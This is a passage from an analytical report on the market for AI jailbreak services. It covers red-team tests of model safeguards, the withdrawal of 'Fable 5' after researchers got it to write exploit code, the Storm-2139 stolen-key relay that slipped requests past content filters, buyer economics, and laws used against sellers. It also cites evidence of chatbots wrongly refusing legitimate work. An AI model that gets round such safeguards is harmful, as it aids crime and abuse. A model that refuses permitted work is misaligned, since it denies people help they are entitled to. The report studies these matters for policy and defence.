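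| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| Before launch in 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Found in every round, sometimes within hours |
| Before launch in June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Several | None in over 1,000 hours of outside testing |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Chemical, biological or cyber | None below an estimated cost of $14,000 |

In tests of biological-misuse safeguards described in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), testers broke an earlier system with a publicly known method but had to invent a new one for a later system, which took about 40 times as long. The increase doesn't apply to safeguards in general, because the tests compared two different systems and biological misuse is among the best-defended categories. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, Davies (2025) put the time needed to break safeguards at about five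 hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

AISI concluded that a model's resistance to jailbreaking depends more on the work its developer puts into safeguards than on the model's general ability. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance that AISI measured.

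In 2026, several hours of expert work could still be enough to bypass a model's safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced and fixed the attacks that AISI reported before launch, according to the security company Penligent. AISI expected further testing to uncover similar attacks.

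*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. FAR.AI found no reliable way to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol for up to $14,000, although AISI had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours in testing before its launch. OpenAI's repairs may explain the difference, or AISI's experts may be better attackers. In either case, a skilled attacker might still succeed for less than $14,000.

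Developers can hurt a seller as much by fixing jailbreaks quickly as by building strong filters. If a seller had to spend $14,000 on a jailbreak that lasted one month, he would need 47 customers at $300 a month to recover the money, or 1,078 at Kriminal's lowest price of $12.99. If the jailbreak lasted a year, he would need only 4 customers at the higher price or 90 at the lower one.

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also jailbroken in the same tests, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. The cheapest jailbreak must therefore have cost about $140 or less. Eleven customers paying $12.99 a month would cover that in one month. A seller whose customers don't need the best model will choose one that is cheap to jailbreak, so a developer that strengthens its safeguards may mostly send this business to a competitor. Kriminal, which ran mainly on Grok, fits that pattern.

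### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic disputed the claim, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. In a separate finding that had much larger consequences, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

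The US government learned of Amazon's report. On June 12, Anthropic received an order under export control rules to immediately cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later found that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the older and less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. It had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the claim. The government's letter, by contrast, gave no details of its security concern.

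On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce". Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

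Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the filter inconvenienced honest programmers while adding little security. The episode may also lead to more identity checks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

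Part of the problem was that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores, and on Anthropic's account Amazon's finding would probably get that rating. Security researchers can now submit suspected Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

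The scale also helps explain which jailbreaks are worth selling. A seller wants one that works for many customers' purposes, takes little skill to use and is hard for anyone else to find, so a narrow jailbreak like Amazon's would make a poor product.

### The pause in November 2026

Later in the year, Anthropic decided that its filters were not good enough for its next models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on November 30 that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the filters. The pause keeps the new models away from jailbreak sellers and from all honest customers without special access.

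Existing models and competitors' models remained on sale, so sellers still had many models to use. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices spread because recruits, customers and the press pressure other companies to match them. If safeguards spread this way, sellers will lose the alternatives that are easy to bypass. FAR.AI's results suggest that this had not happened by July.

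### How the contest differs from the one over radar

AI developers can see much more than police enforcing radar detector bans could. Police equipment had to be within range of a car to find a radar detector in it, while a developer receives every request its customers make, including a jailbreak seller's failed attempts. A developer may still fail to recognise a harmful request, especially if it comes through a stolen account.

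AI developers can also fix their safeguards faster than police could replace their equipment. When manufacturers redesigned radar detectors to evade the devices police used to find them, police had to buy new devices. Texas had spent about $150,000 on its existing ones. Anthropic trained its new filter in less than three weeks and applied it to every Fable 5 user at once.

Sellers can also adapt quickly. A driver whose radar detector became obsolete had to buy another, but a jailbreak seller can switch every customer to a new jailbreak, or to a different company's model, without sending them anything. A developer's mistakes also affect more people than a police officer's. An officer who wrongly suspects a trucker delays one truck, while a badly adjusted filter can interrupt honest users worldwide.

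A developer loses these advantages once it publishes a model's weights. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The developer is then worse off than police facing radar detectors, who could use better radar on the next patrol.

A hosted model's safeguards can delay misuse until open models catch up, but that delay also seems to be shrinking. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. During that time, defenders can use the better model to find and fix flaws, provided its filters don't block this work.

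## What will drive demand for AI bypass tools

Stronger safeguards raise costs for jailbreak sellers but can also bring them customers, because more refusals give more people a reason to look for a workaround. How many of those people will pay depends on what they want, how often AI systems refuse them, and what they can get for free.

### Buyers and their motives

People try to get past AI safeguards for at least five reasons. Some want help with a crime, some want sexual content, and some have legitimate work that a system wrongly refuses. Others are curious or resent being controlled. The evidence on the size of each group is indirect.

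Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. In mid-2024, 42% of those who answered the question had met a refusal, and 28% had tried to get the answer anyway. Since about 36% of a representative sample used chatbots that often, roughly one British adult in ten had tried to get past a refusal. But the survey did not separate people who rephrased a question from people who used a jailbreak prompt.

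Curiosity is probably the most common motive. About 14% of the weekly users had tried to get round a refusal to test the chatbot's limits, 13% for entertainment and 13% to get particular information; some gave more than one reason. The questionnaire offered only those three motives, so it could not measure crime or resentment. Curious people are poor customers, because a few free attempts may satisfy them. Some compete with the sellers by sharing prompts online. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of shared jailbreak prompts, counted 803 accounts that wrote or passed them on, including 28 that kept refining them for more than 100 days.

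Criminals are a smaller group. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a large archive of cybercrime forums for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, but never more than 25 at a time about WormGPT. The Russian service whose code leaked had only about 200 paying customers.

The market for sexual content includes adults who want explicit fiction, which they can often get legally, and people who want illegal abusive material. Few of the GitHub programs that 10a Labs counted were for sexual role-play or stories, but there is direct evidence that some people will pay for sexual content. In 2023 a forum seller offered to turn a photograph of any woman into a nude image for $1, or 90 images for $75.

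AI systems may wrongly refuse the work of only a few professionals, but those professionals are refused often and lose money when it happens. A penetration tester may have several requests refused in a day, while an accountant may never have one refused. AI systems wrongly refuse ordinary users too. One person in Grosse and Ebert's survey was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

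Resentment is the hardest motive to measure, and none of these studies examined it. It may affect supply more than sales, since people who object to safety training on principle, such as the developer of the free tool for removing refusals, tend to give their work away.

### When a bypass is worth paying for

A person has reason to pay for a jailbreak service when

*n* × *r* × *v* × *s* > *p* + *e*

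and no substitute would leave them better off. Here *n* is the number of tasks they give an AI system each month, *r* is the share it refuses, *v* is what a refused task would be worth to them, and *s* is the share of refused tasks that the service completes. On the other side, *p* is the monthly price and *e* is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost.

Suppose someone has 40 tasks a month, their usual chatbot refuses 10% of them, and each refused task is worth $15 (these numbers are invented). A service that succeeds on 80% of the refused tasks is worth 4 × $15 × 0.8 = $48 a month. If it costs $20 and carries $5 of risk, the buyer gains $23 a month. The table compares this with a lower refusal rate and with a free uncensored model that succeeds 60% of the time and carries the same risk.

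| Invented example | Monthly value | Price plus risk | What the buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service, 10% refused | $48.00 | $25 | $23.00 |
| Free model, 10% refused | $36.00 | $5 | $31.00 |
| Paid service, 3% refused | $14.40 | $25 | −$10.60 |
| Free model, 3% refused | $10.80 | $5 | $5.80 |

At a 10% refusal rate, this customer already does better with the free model than with the seller's product, keeping $31 rather than $23, even though the free model fails twice as often. Without the free model, the customer would buy from the seller at a 10% refusal rate but not at 3%. The break-even point is just over 5%.

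Competition from free models limits what a seller can charge. If a customer's refused tasks are worth $60 a month in total, and the paid service completes an additional 20% of them, it is worth only $12 a month more than the free model. A seller can charge more if the free model is a nuisance to install or run. The customer would choose the $20 service if avoiding that inconvenience were worth more than $8 a month.

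A fraudster who has 20 tasks refused a month, each worth $50, would gain an extra $200 from a paid service's better success rate, so a $20 price would hardly matter. Paid services will therefore probably keep customers who often have valuable tasks refused, and lose most of the others to free models.

A radar detector is easier to justify buying than a subscription to an AI jailbreak service. A $200 detector that prevents one $150 ticket a year pays for itself in 16 months and keeps saving the driver money after that. A $20 monthly subscription costs $320 over the same period, and its benefit ends when the payments do. The need for a detector is also more dependable, because a speed limit can stay the same for years, while one update can change how often an AI model refuses requests.

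The model poorly describes buyers motivated by curiosity or resentment. A curious person values the tenth successful jailbreak much less than the first, and someone who resents control may pay for an uncensored model without having in mind any task that other models refuse. The model also assumes that buyers know the success rate, but many probably don't because the market has so many fakes.

Demand for bypass products can fall because models refuse less, which can happen for good or bad reasons. A developer may make its filters more precise, so that they stop blocking harmless requests, or it may stop refusing harmful ones. In early 2026, people used Grok's image generator to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and anyone who could do that had no need to pay the forum seller's $1 price.

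### What criminals use AI for

Criminals may be less reliable customers for jailbreak services than they seem, because much of what they ask an AI system to do looks ordinary. In June 2026 Rapid7 reported that criminals mostly used AI to speed up routine work, such as writing phishing messages, researching targets, fixing code, translating messages to victims and sorting stolen data. A chatbot has no obvious reason to refuse to translate a polite email or repair a faulty script. A criminal may therefore give an AI system hundreds of tasks a month and need a jailbreak for only a few.

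Hughes and colleagues found similar results on the forums. Two researchers read more than 3,000 threads closely, and the team later extended the data to July 2026. Experienced programmers used ordinary chatbots instead of web searches and reference sheets, and they didn't need a jailbreak to do so. From January 2026, many forum users adopted Claude, again mostly for general programming. The clearest criminal uses were in businesses that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

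Forum users often discussed criminal chatbots, but many of their posts asked for free access or speculated about the future, and hardly any described using one successfully. The apparent makers of one product conceded that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak. This fits the purchase model, since these customers had few tasks that ordinary chatbots refused, and they could use a jailbreak for free. Many forum users may also just have had little money.

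Rapid7 thinks AI lets less skilled people commit crimes they could not have managed before. Hughes and colleagues found little sign of this in hacking, because beginners could already get ready-made scripts and could not spot the mistakes in code a chatbot wrote. The disagreement is partly about which crimes count. A beginner can use a well-written scam email without understanding how the AI produced it, but has to understand malicious code to repair it.

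The forum study has the better evidence on hacking because it drew on many conversations among people with nothing to sell the researchers. But it covers only forums that anyone can join, so it could have missed skilled groups that work in private. It also ends in July 2026, before the release of the strongest open-weight models. If newer models can find their own mistakes, they will be more useful to beginners, who will then gain more from getting them to do tasks they would otherwise refuse.

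Safeguards seem to have affected this demand already. By late 2024, forum users were complaining that jailbreaks for the main chatbots had become hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many turned to open models they could run themselves, although these were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to stop many abuses from growing, even though a determined person can get past them.

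Demand for cheap accounts can be mistaken for demand for jailbreaks. Forum users often wanted a premium account because they kept reaching usage limits, and Rapid7 found that free tools and stolen accounts were often the default at the low end of the market. Lower subscription prices would reduce this demand, but more precise filters would not.

### Britain's age checks

Radar detectors reached a mass market after the 55 mph limit turned ordinary drivers into offenders. Britain has a more recent example of a control that affects ordinary people. On 25 July 2025, new duties under the Online Safety Act required pornography sites, among others, to check users' ages by effective means, such as estimating age from a face or matching a photo to an identity document. Users can get round the check with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. VPNs are not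 mainly bypass products, since people also use them for privacy and security.

Demand rose immediately, from about 650,000 daily VPN users in Britain before the checks began to more than 1.4 million in mid-August (The Independent, 2025). The number fell to about one million by the end of September, according to MediaCat's *No signs Online Safety Act fuelling dark traffic*, and to about 900,000 in November. About two-thirds of the increase had disappeared within four months, but use was still nearly 40% higher than before the checks began.

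Download figures suggest a more lasting change. Compare the Cloud's *UK age verification law drove VPN downloads above 800,000 a month* cites Cybernews research that put downloads at over two million in August 2025 and still close to 800,000 in April 2026. Daily use measures demand better, because someone who tries three apps and keeps none is counted as three downloads without becoming a regular user. The daily figures are also estimates, and Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* names their source as Apptopia, an outside data company.

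Most people responded to age checks without using a VPN. The 32 services that gave data to Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, though one person could account for several. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. Unrecorded VPN use could explain some of that fall, but in a separate survey 47% of adults said they were watching less pornography. Other users moved to sites without checks, some of which became more popular.

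Children also preferred the easier substitute. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) describes a survey that the British government commissioned of 2,299 people aged 11 to 17. In May 2026, 53% said they had deliberately chosen a site, app or game to avoid an age check, while only 10% said they had got past one by changing their apparent location. Among those who had used a VPN, privacy was the most common reason, at 30%, while 22% wanted to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. Some 36% said their VPN was free, and 43% said a parent paid for it.

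In the same survey, 44% of children who had got past a check said that harder checks would deter them, 40% named a permanent account ban and 39% named a message to their parents. These answers are weak evidence of what the children would do, but a ban could be a real loss for someone whose AI account holds years of work and conversations.

The British episode suggests that a new control can create a large burst of demand within weeks, and that much of it fades once people comply, give up or find an easier way. An adult could pass the age check in a minute, but a chatbot user who gets a refusal usually has no way to prove a good purpose. Where developers don't offer one, more of the demand for AI bypass tools may last.

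### Three courses to 2030

Free and cheap uncensored models will probably take most of the demand, with paid jailbreak services remaining a small business. This requires open models to stay only months behind closed ones and hosting to stay cheap, as was the case in 2026. Sellers would keep some customers who value convenience, but they could not charge much more than it costs to run an open model. Use of bypass tools could still grow a great deal, but little of that use would involve a sale.

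A mass market could develop if a control began to affect most people's everyday use of AI. Governments might require identity checks for chatbots, or a serious attack might lead developers to make their filters much stricter. Many people would notice, since Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that two-thirds of British adults use them too. Paid services would benefit only if the free substitutes were inconvenient or much worse. An identity check that most people are willing to complete would probably produce a short burst of demand like the one in 2025. Frequent refusals of ordinary requests would give people a lasting reason to pay, as the 55 mph limit did for drivers.

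The third possibility is a small, expensive market that serves mainly criminals. This would happen only if open developers withheld the weights of their most capable models, and closed developers made jailbreaks scarce and stopped mistakenly refusing honest users. Most customers would then have no reason to buy, but those with valuable criminal uses would have no good substitute and would pay more. Developers have taken some steps in this direction. For example, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, although it did release them later.

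Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of bypass services to measure how well safeguards work. Price alone is ambiguous because it rises both when jailbreaks become scarce and when more people want them. The number of sales helps separate the two, since scarcity reduces sales and growing demand increases them. Researchers would also need to test what they buy so that they can exclude fraudulent offers.

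| Sign to watch | Free models take most demand | Mass market | Small criminal market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of services that work | Falls towards the cost of running an open model | Rises at first, then falls as sellers enter | Rises and stays high |
| Number of paying customers | Flat or falling | Rises sharply and stays high | Falls |
| Use of uncensored models | Keeps growing | Jumps soon after a new control | Stalls as the models fall behind |
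| Typical paying customer | Someone who wants convenience | An ordinary chatbot user | A criminal with valuable refused tasks |
| Where sellers advertise | Open web, beside legal hosts | Social media and app stores | Closed forums |

These signs can change within months, so it matters when they are measured. British VPN use was double its earlier level in August 2025, but less than 40% above it by November. The British government expects to bar under-16s from some social media services from spring 2027, which will offer another chance to see how long such a rise lasts. Good sales figures for jailbreak services would be more useful, but the best available now come from leaks and sellers' own claims.

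## Laws already used against sellers of AI bypass tools

American law has no general ban on selling AI bypass products, so companies and officials have used laws written for other purposes. Depending on the law, they have to prove that someone broke into a computer, circumvented a lock on a copyrighted work, produced a forbidden kind of image, or lied to a customer. Sellers' legal risk therefore depends largely on how they get access to a model and what they promise their customers.

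### The Storm-2139 case

Microsoft brought the best-documented case. In late July 2024, its staff discovered that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexual images of celebrities with OpenAI's DALL-E image generator. They revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, according to Microsoft's May 2025 account.

Microsoft traced the activity to a group it calls Storm-2139. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the tools consisted of a simple program for requesting images and a relay server that passed the requests to Microsoft's cloud service using stolen keys. The program also helped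 users find ways past the content filters.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. When the filings became public on January 10, 2025, Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reported that the judge had authorised the company to seize a website the group relied on. Members of the group began blaming one another. Some people posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online, and others emailed the lawyers tips. One anonymous tip described a relay with more than 3,500 users.

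In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of Britain, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason.

The amended complaint makes seven claims, which are allegations and not findings by the court.

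| Claim | What Microsoft has to prove | Whom it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without authorisation that caused damage and at least $5,000 in losses within a year | Sellers and users |
| Section 1201(a)(1), circumvention | Getting round a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work | Sellers and users |
| Section 1201(a)(2), trafficking | Supplying technology designed mainly for such circumvention | Sellers |
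| Trademark law | Use of Microsoft's name that is likely to confuse people about the source of the images | Most sellers, and users who made abusive images |
| Racketeering law | An organised group that carried out a pattern of fraud | Sellers, and users who made abusive images |
| Trespass, under Virginia law | Deliberate unauthorised use of Microsoft's computers that caused harm | Sellers and users |
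| Interference with contracts, under Virginia law | Knowing interference with Microsoft's customer contracts | Sellers and users |

The computer-misuse claim covers three users who, as far as Microsoft could tell, never made an image that broke its rules. Their alleged offence was using the stolen keys, so Microsoft doesn't need to prove a jailbreak to win against them. Yuen's version of the relay was built for Google's cloud service. Microsoft does not accuse him of breaking into its own computers, and the trafficking and racketeering claims cover him instead.

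The trademark claim came from a safety feature in Microsoft's service, which attaches hidden data to each image to show that AI made it. That data includes the company's trademark, so the group was allegedly distributing abusive images labeled as coming from Microsoft.

### What the lawsuit achieved

Microsoft says that in September 2024, three months before it sued, it stopped the abuse of the stolen keys it knew about by cancelling and replacing them. The lawsuit also allowed Microsoft to seize the website and identify some of the people involved.

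The seizure worked even though most of the defendants lived abroad. Microsoft argued that the Virginia court had jurisdiction partly because the companies that run all .org and .net addresses are based in the state. A court can order such a company to hand over an address without finding the person who registered it. The FCC had no similar option against C.T.S. Technology, the Chinese jammer seller.

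Microsoft can also ask a court to act before the defendants learn of the case, so they don't have time to move. In an interview about its work against malicious software, Microsoft (2025) said a court can also appoint a monitor who can approve the seizure of a new address within 24 to 48 hours. A jailbreak seller who can replace a website in a day would still be a difficult target, but Microsoft would not need a new lawsuit for each new address.

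Criminal punishment has been much slower. In May 2025, Microsoft was referring people in the United States and elsewhere to the police over Storm-2139, but by mid-2026 its case list, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, still showed no arrests in the case. The same list reports arrests in Nigeria over one phishing service and prison sentences of two to three years in Egypt over another. The Egyptian sentences came 15 months after Microsoft's court action, so prosecutions over Storm-2139 could still follow.

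Microsoft said its lawsuit strongly deterred the group. The members' quarrels suggest they were frightened, but the lawsuit did not deter other sellers. Almost two years after the seizure, Google exposed Jet Night, which resold access to leading models through stolen keys.

### Sellers who pay for their own accounts

A seller who jailbreaks a model through an account he pays for is harder to sue for computer misuse. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that using information for a forbidden purpose does not by itself break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the person was allowed to obtain it. If the seller of Kriminal, the jailbreak service built mainly on Grok, paid for his access, xAI had allowed him to send requests to its model. The case against him would be stronger if xAI banned him and he came back under another name. In 2016 a federal appeals court found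 that a company had broken the act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

Contract law better covers a seller who pays for his own account. An AI company would have to show that he accepted its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. The terms do not bind his customers, who may never have dealt with the AI company. Suing an anonymous seller with a small income is also rarely worth the trouble, so the main use of the contract is to justify closing his account. Microsoft made no claim for breach of contract against Storm-2139, probably because the group was using other people's accounts.

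Neither kind of law does much about uncensored models. Someone who alters an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer has not accessed anyone else's computer, though the model's licence may forbid some uses.

Critics of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act worry about its effect on security researchers, who also test systems without permission. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and a researcher who tests a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous advice can't be sure the work counts as security research. But the claims against Storm-2139 depend on stolen keys, which honest researchers don't need. A researcher with a valid account has much more reason to fear losing it than facing a similar lawsuit.

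### Copyright law and circumvention tools

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act looks more like a law against bypass products. Congress passed it in 1998, mainly to protect films, music and software from people who break digital locks. It prohibits selling or giving away a tool that meets any one of three conditions:

- its maker designed it primarily to circumvent an access control;
- it has only limited commercial use apart from circumvention;
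- the seller markets it for circumvention.

Like the Clean Air Act's rule on parts that defeat emissions controls, this test can cover a product with a harmless label. But it applies only if the safeguard "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, meaning that people normally need to supply some information or apply some process, with the owner's authority, to get in. A password is the standard example. Kriminal's promise of "no filters, no guardrails", which might seem to meet the third condition by itself, matters under this test only if the guardrails control access in this way.

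The Copyright Office considered how this applies to AI in 2024, after researchers and their supporters asked for an exemption. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group that promotes legal protection for security research, supported the request. It argued that the lack of clear protection was likely to discourage people from testing AI systems for problems other than security flaws.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concluded that safeguards such as filters, standing instructions and trained refusals probably do not control access in the legal sense. Users can get past them with an almost unlimited variety of ordinary requests, without supplying anything special. The safeguards are also unreliable, and the Office cited a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content when nobody was trying to evade them.

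Even if safeguards did control access, the Office doubted that a jailbreak prompt would count as circumvention. The system processes it like any other prompt, so the user has not removed or disabled anything. Any consequences come from the company's terms of service.

Retraining a model to weaken its refusals did not seem to qualify either. The Office noted that harmless retraining can weaken refusals by accident, which makes refusals hard to regard as a lock. Its reasoning suggests that section 1201 does not cover most sellers of uncensored models, although the researchers' request concerned models that companies host.

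The Office also questioned what copyrighted work a jailbreak would give access to. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects AI models. Even if it does, a chatbot user who gets a forbidden answer may not have gained access to the model in the legal sense, because the user has no copy of the software that produced the answer.

### Stolen keys under section 1201

Account checks are different, because an API key or password is the kind of information the law refers to. The Office said that hacking a login system could violate section 1201. But it also noted that most trial courts to consider the question had found no circumvention where someone entered a valid password without permission. In those courts' view, a person who uses a valid password is gaining access in the normal way.

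This is a serious problem for Microsoft's copyright claims against Storm-2139, since the stolen keys were valid until the company cancelled them. In its complaint, Microsoft tries to avoid the problem by alleging more than password theft. It says the group's software manipulated the account details in each request, imitated genuine traffic and used technical means to get round the filters. Microsoft also says that it wrote the filtering software and holds the copyright in it, which would make that software the copyrighted work the group accessed.

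A court could accept the argument about manipulated requests without treating an ordinary jailbreak as circumvention. The order allowing Microsoft to seize the website was preliminary, so it did not settle either point.

Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, and the same for trafficking. For 2,500 acts, each claim would be worth $500,000 to $6.25 million, and Microsoft wouldn't have to prove how much money it lost. Even if it wins, it may have trouble collecting from defendants in Iran or Vietnam.

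The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, disagreed with the Office about some jailbreaks. It thought section 1201 would cover a jailbreak that made a model reveal its hidden standing instructions. The argument for applying the law is stronger there than for most jailbreaks, because the instructions are a written text that the developer has tried to keep secret. NTIA's view would matter little to a seller whose customers want jailbreaks for writing phishing emails.

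Copyright law gives companies a faster way to act against a seller's website. Richard Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, said the company looks for its own programming interfaces in malicious software and sends copyright notices to the firms hosting it. Microsoft cannot force foreign hosts to comply, but it shares the notices with them and with the police. The Supreme Court left open whether such interfaces can be copyrighted when it decided Google's 2021 case against Oracle in Google's favor on fair use grounds, although Boscovich said American courts had ruled in that case that they can. The method also doesn't help against a jailbreak service that contains none of the AI company's code.

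### What the ruling means for researchers

The Copyright Office refused the exemption because it thought researchers didn't need one. It added that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that everyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed this reasoning because the Office had said that common research methods do not violate section 1201.

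NTIA still wanted the exemption. It accepted researchers' statements that fear of section 1201 discouraged their work, and it warned more generally that companies use access controls to block repairs and unwelcome research (NTIA, 2024). The Office replied that nobody had identified a project that section 1201 had stopped. An exemption requires a preponderance of evidence (Federal Register, 2024), and most of the evidence concerned account bans. One group of researchers left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of their main jailbreak tests partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. The image company Midjourney banned a researcher more than once, but he opened new accounts and finished his project.

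The Office had the better argument on the evidence it received, although projects that researchers never started are hard to document. But its opinion does not bind the courts, and Microsoft argued for a broader reading in court four months later. The exemption process can protect only people who circumvent a control, not those who supply the tools. If a court accepted that jailbreaks are circumvention, a researcher who published a program for testing chatbots could face the same trafficking claim as a criminal seller. The narrow reading protects that researcher but leaves most jailbreak sellers outside section 1201.

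### Undressing apps and tools for making abuse images

Lawmakers have gone further against AI tools that produce sexual images of real people, such as undressing apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Some sellers use altered open-weight models and others misuse commercial ones, but the laws on these images apply to both. Prosecutors have to prove what kind of image or tool is involved, but don't need to show that anyone bypassed a safeguard.

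The market is much larger than the recorded trade in criminal chatbots. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted 85 undressing sites that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Based on incomplete information, it estimated that the sites could be making up to $36 million a year. That would be about 16 cents per visitor each month, so most visitors probably paid nothing.

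San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024. People had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. The lawsuit relied on existing laws against fake pornography, child abuse images and unfair business practices. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

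Online platforms have sued too. In June 2025 Meta filed a suit in Hong Kong against a local company, Joy Timeline HK, to stop it from advertising its CrushAI undressing apps on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its checks on advertisements. If such a suit succeeds, fewer new customers find the app, but people who already know about it can still get it.

Pressure from regulators can also make a seller stop serving one country. In November 2025 Australia's online safety regulator announced that a British company had blocked Australians from three popular undressing services after an official warning. The services had received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. Like the sites that withdrew from California, they could still operate elsewhere. There is no good measure of how many customers in either place moved to another site.

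The main British offences first applied to people who make and share fake intimate images, and they reach sellers less directly. Sharing such an image without consent became a specific offence in England and Wales in January 2024. Since February 6, 2026, it has also been an offence to create one of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. A customer of an undressing app can therefore commit a crime without showing the picture to anyone.

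The British government also chose to target the supply and possession of tools made to produce child abuse images. It put the offence in the February 2025 bill that also covered devices for stealing cars, with the same maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers tools made or adapted for the purpose, and it applies to people who give them away, as many who alter open-weight models do. In December 2025 the government said it would ban undressing tools too.

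The main American federal law in this area is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act therefore applies to people who publish the images and platforms that host them, but generally not to sellers of the apps used to make them.

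A ban on a type of tool can also criminalise people trying to prevent abuse. Someone testing whether a model will produce child abuse images may have to create illegal material or possess an illegal tool. The legal risk is greater than in other AI research because possessing the images is a serious crime, whatever the tester's motive. The British government responded in November 2025 by proposing to let authorised developers and child-protection groups run such tests. This would protect established organisations better than independent researchers, but few independent researchers have a good reason to produce this material without supervision. The case for a similar ban on general-purpose uncensored models is weaker because they have many lawful uses.

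### Sellers who deceive their buyers

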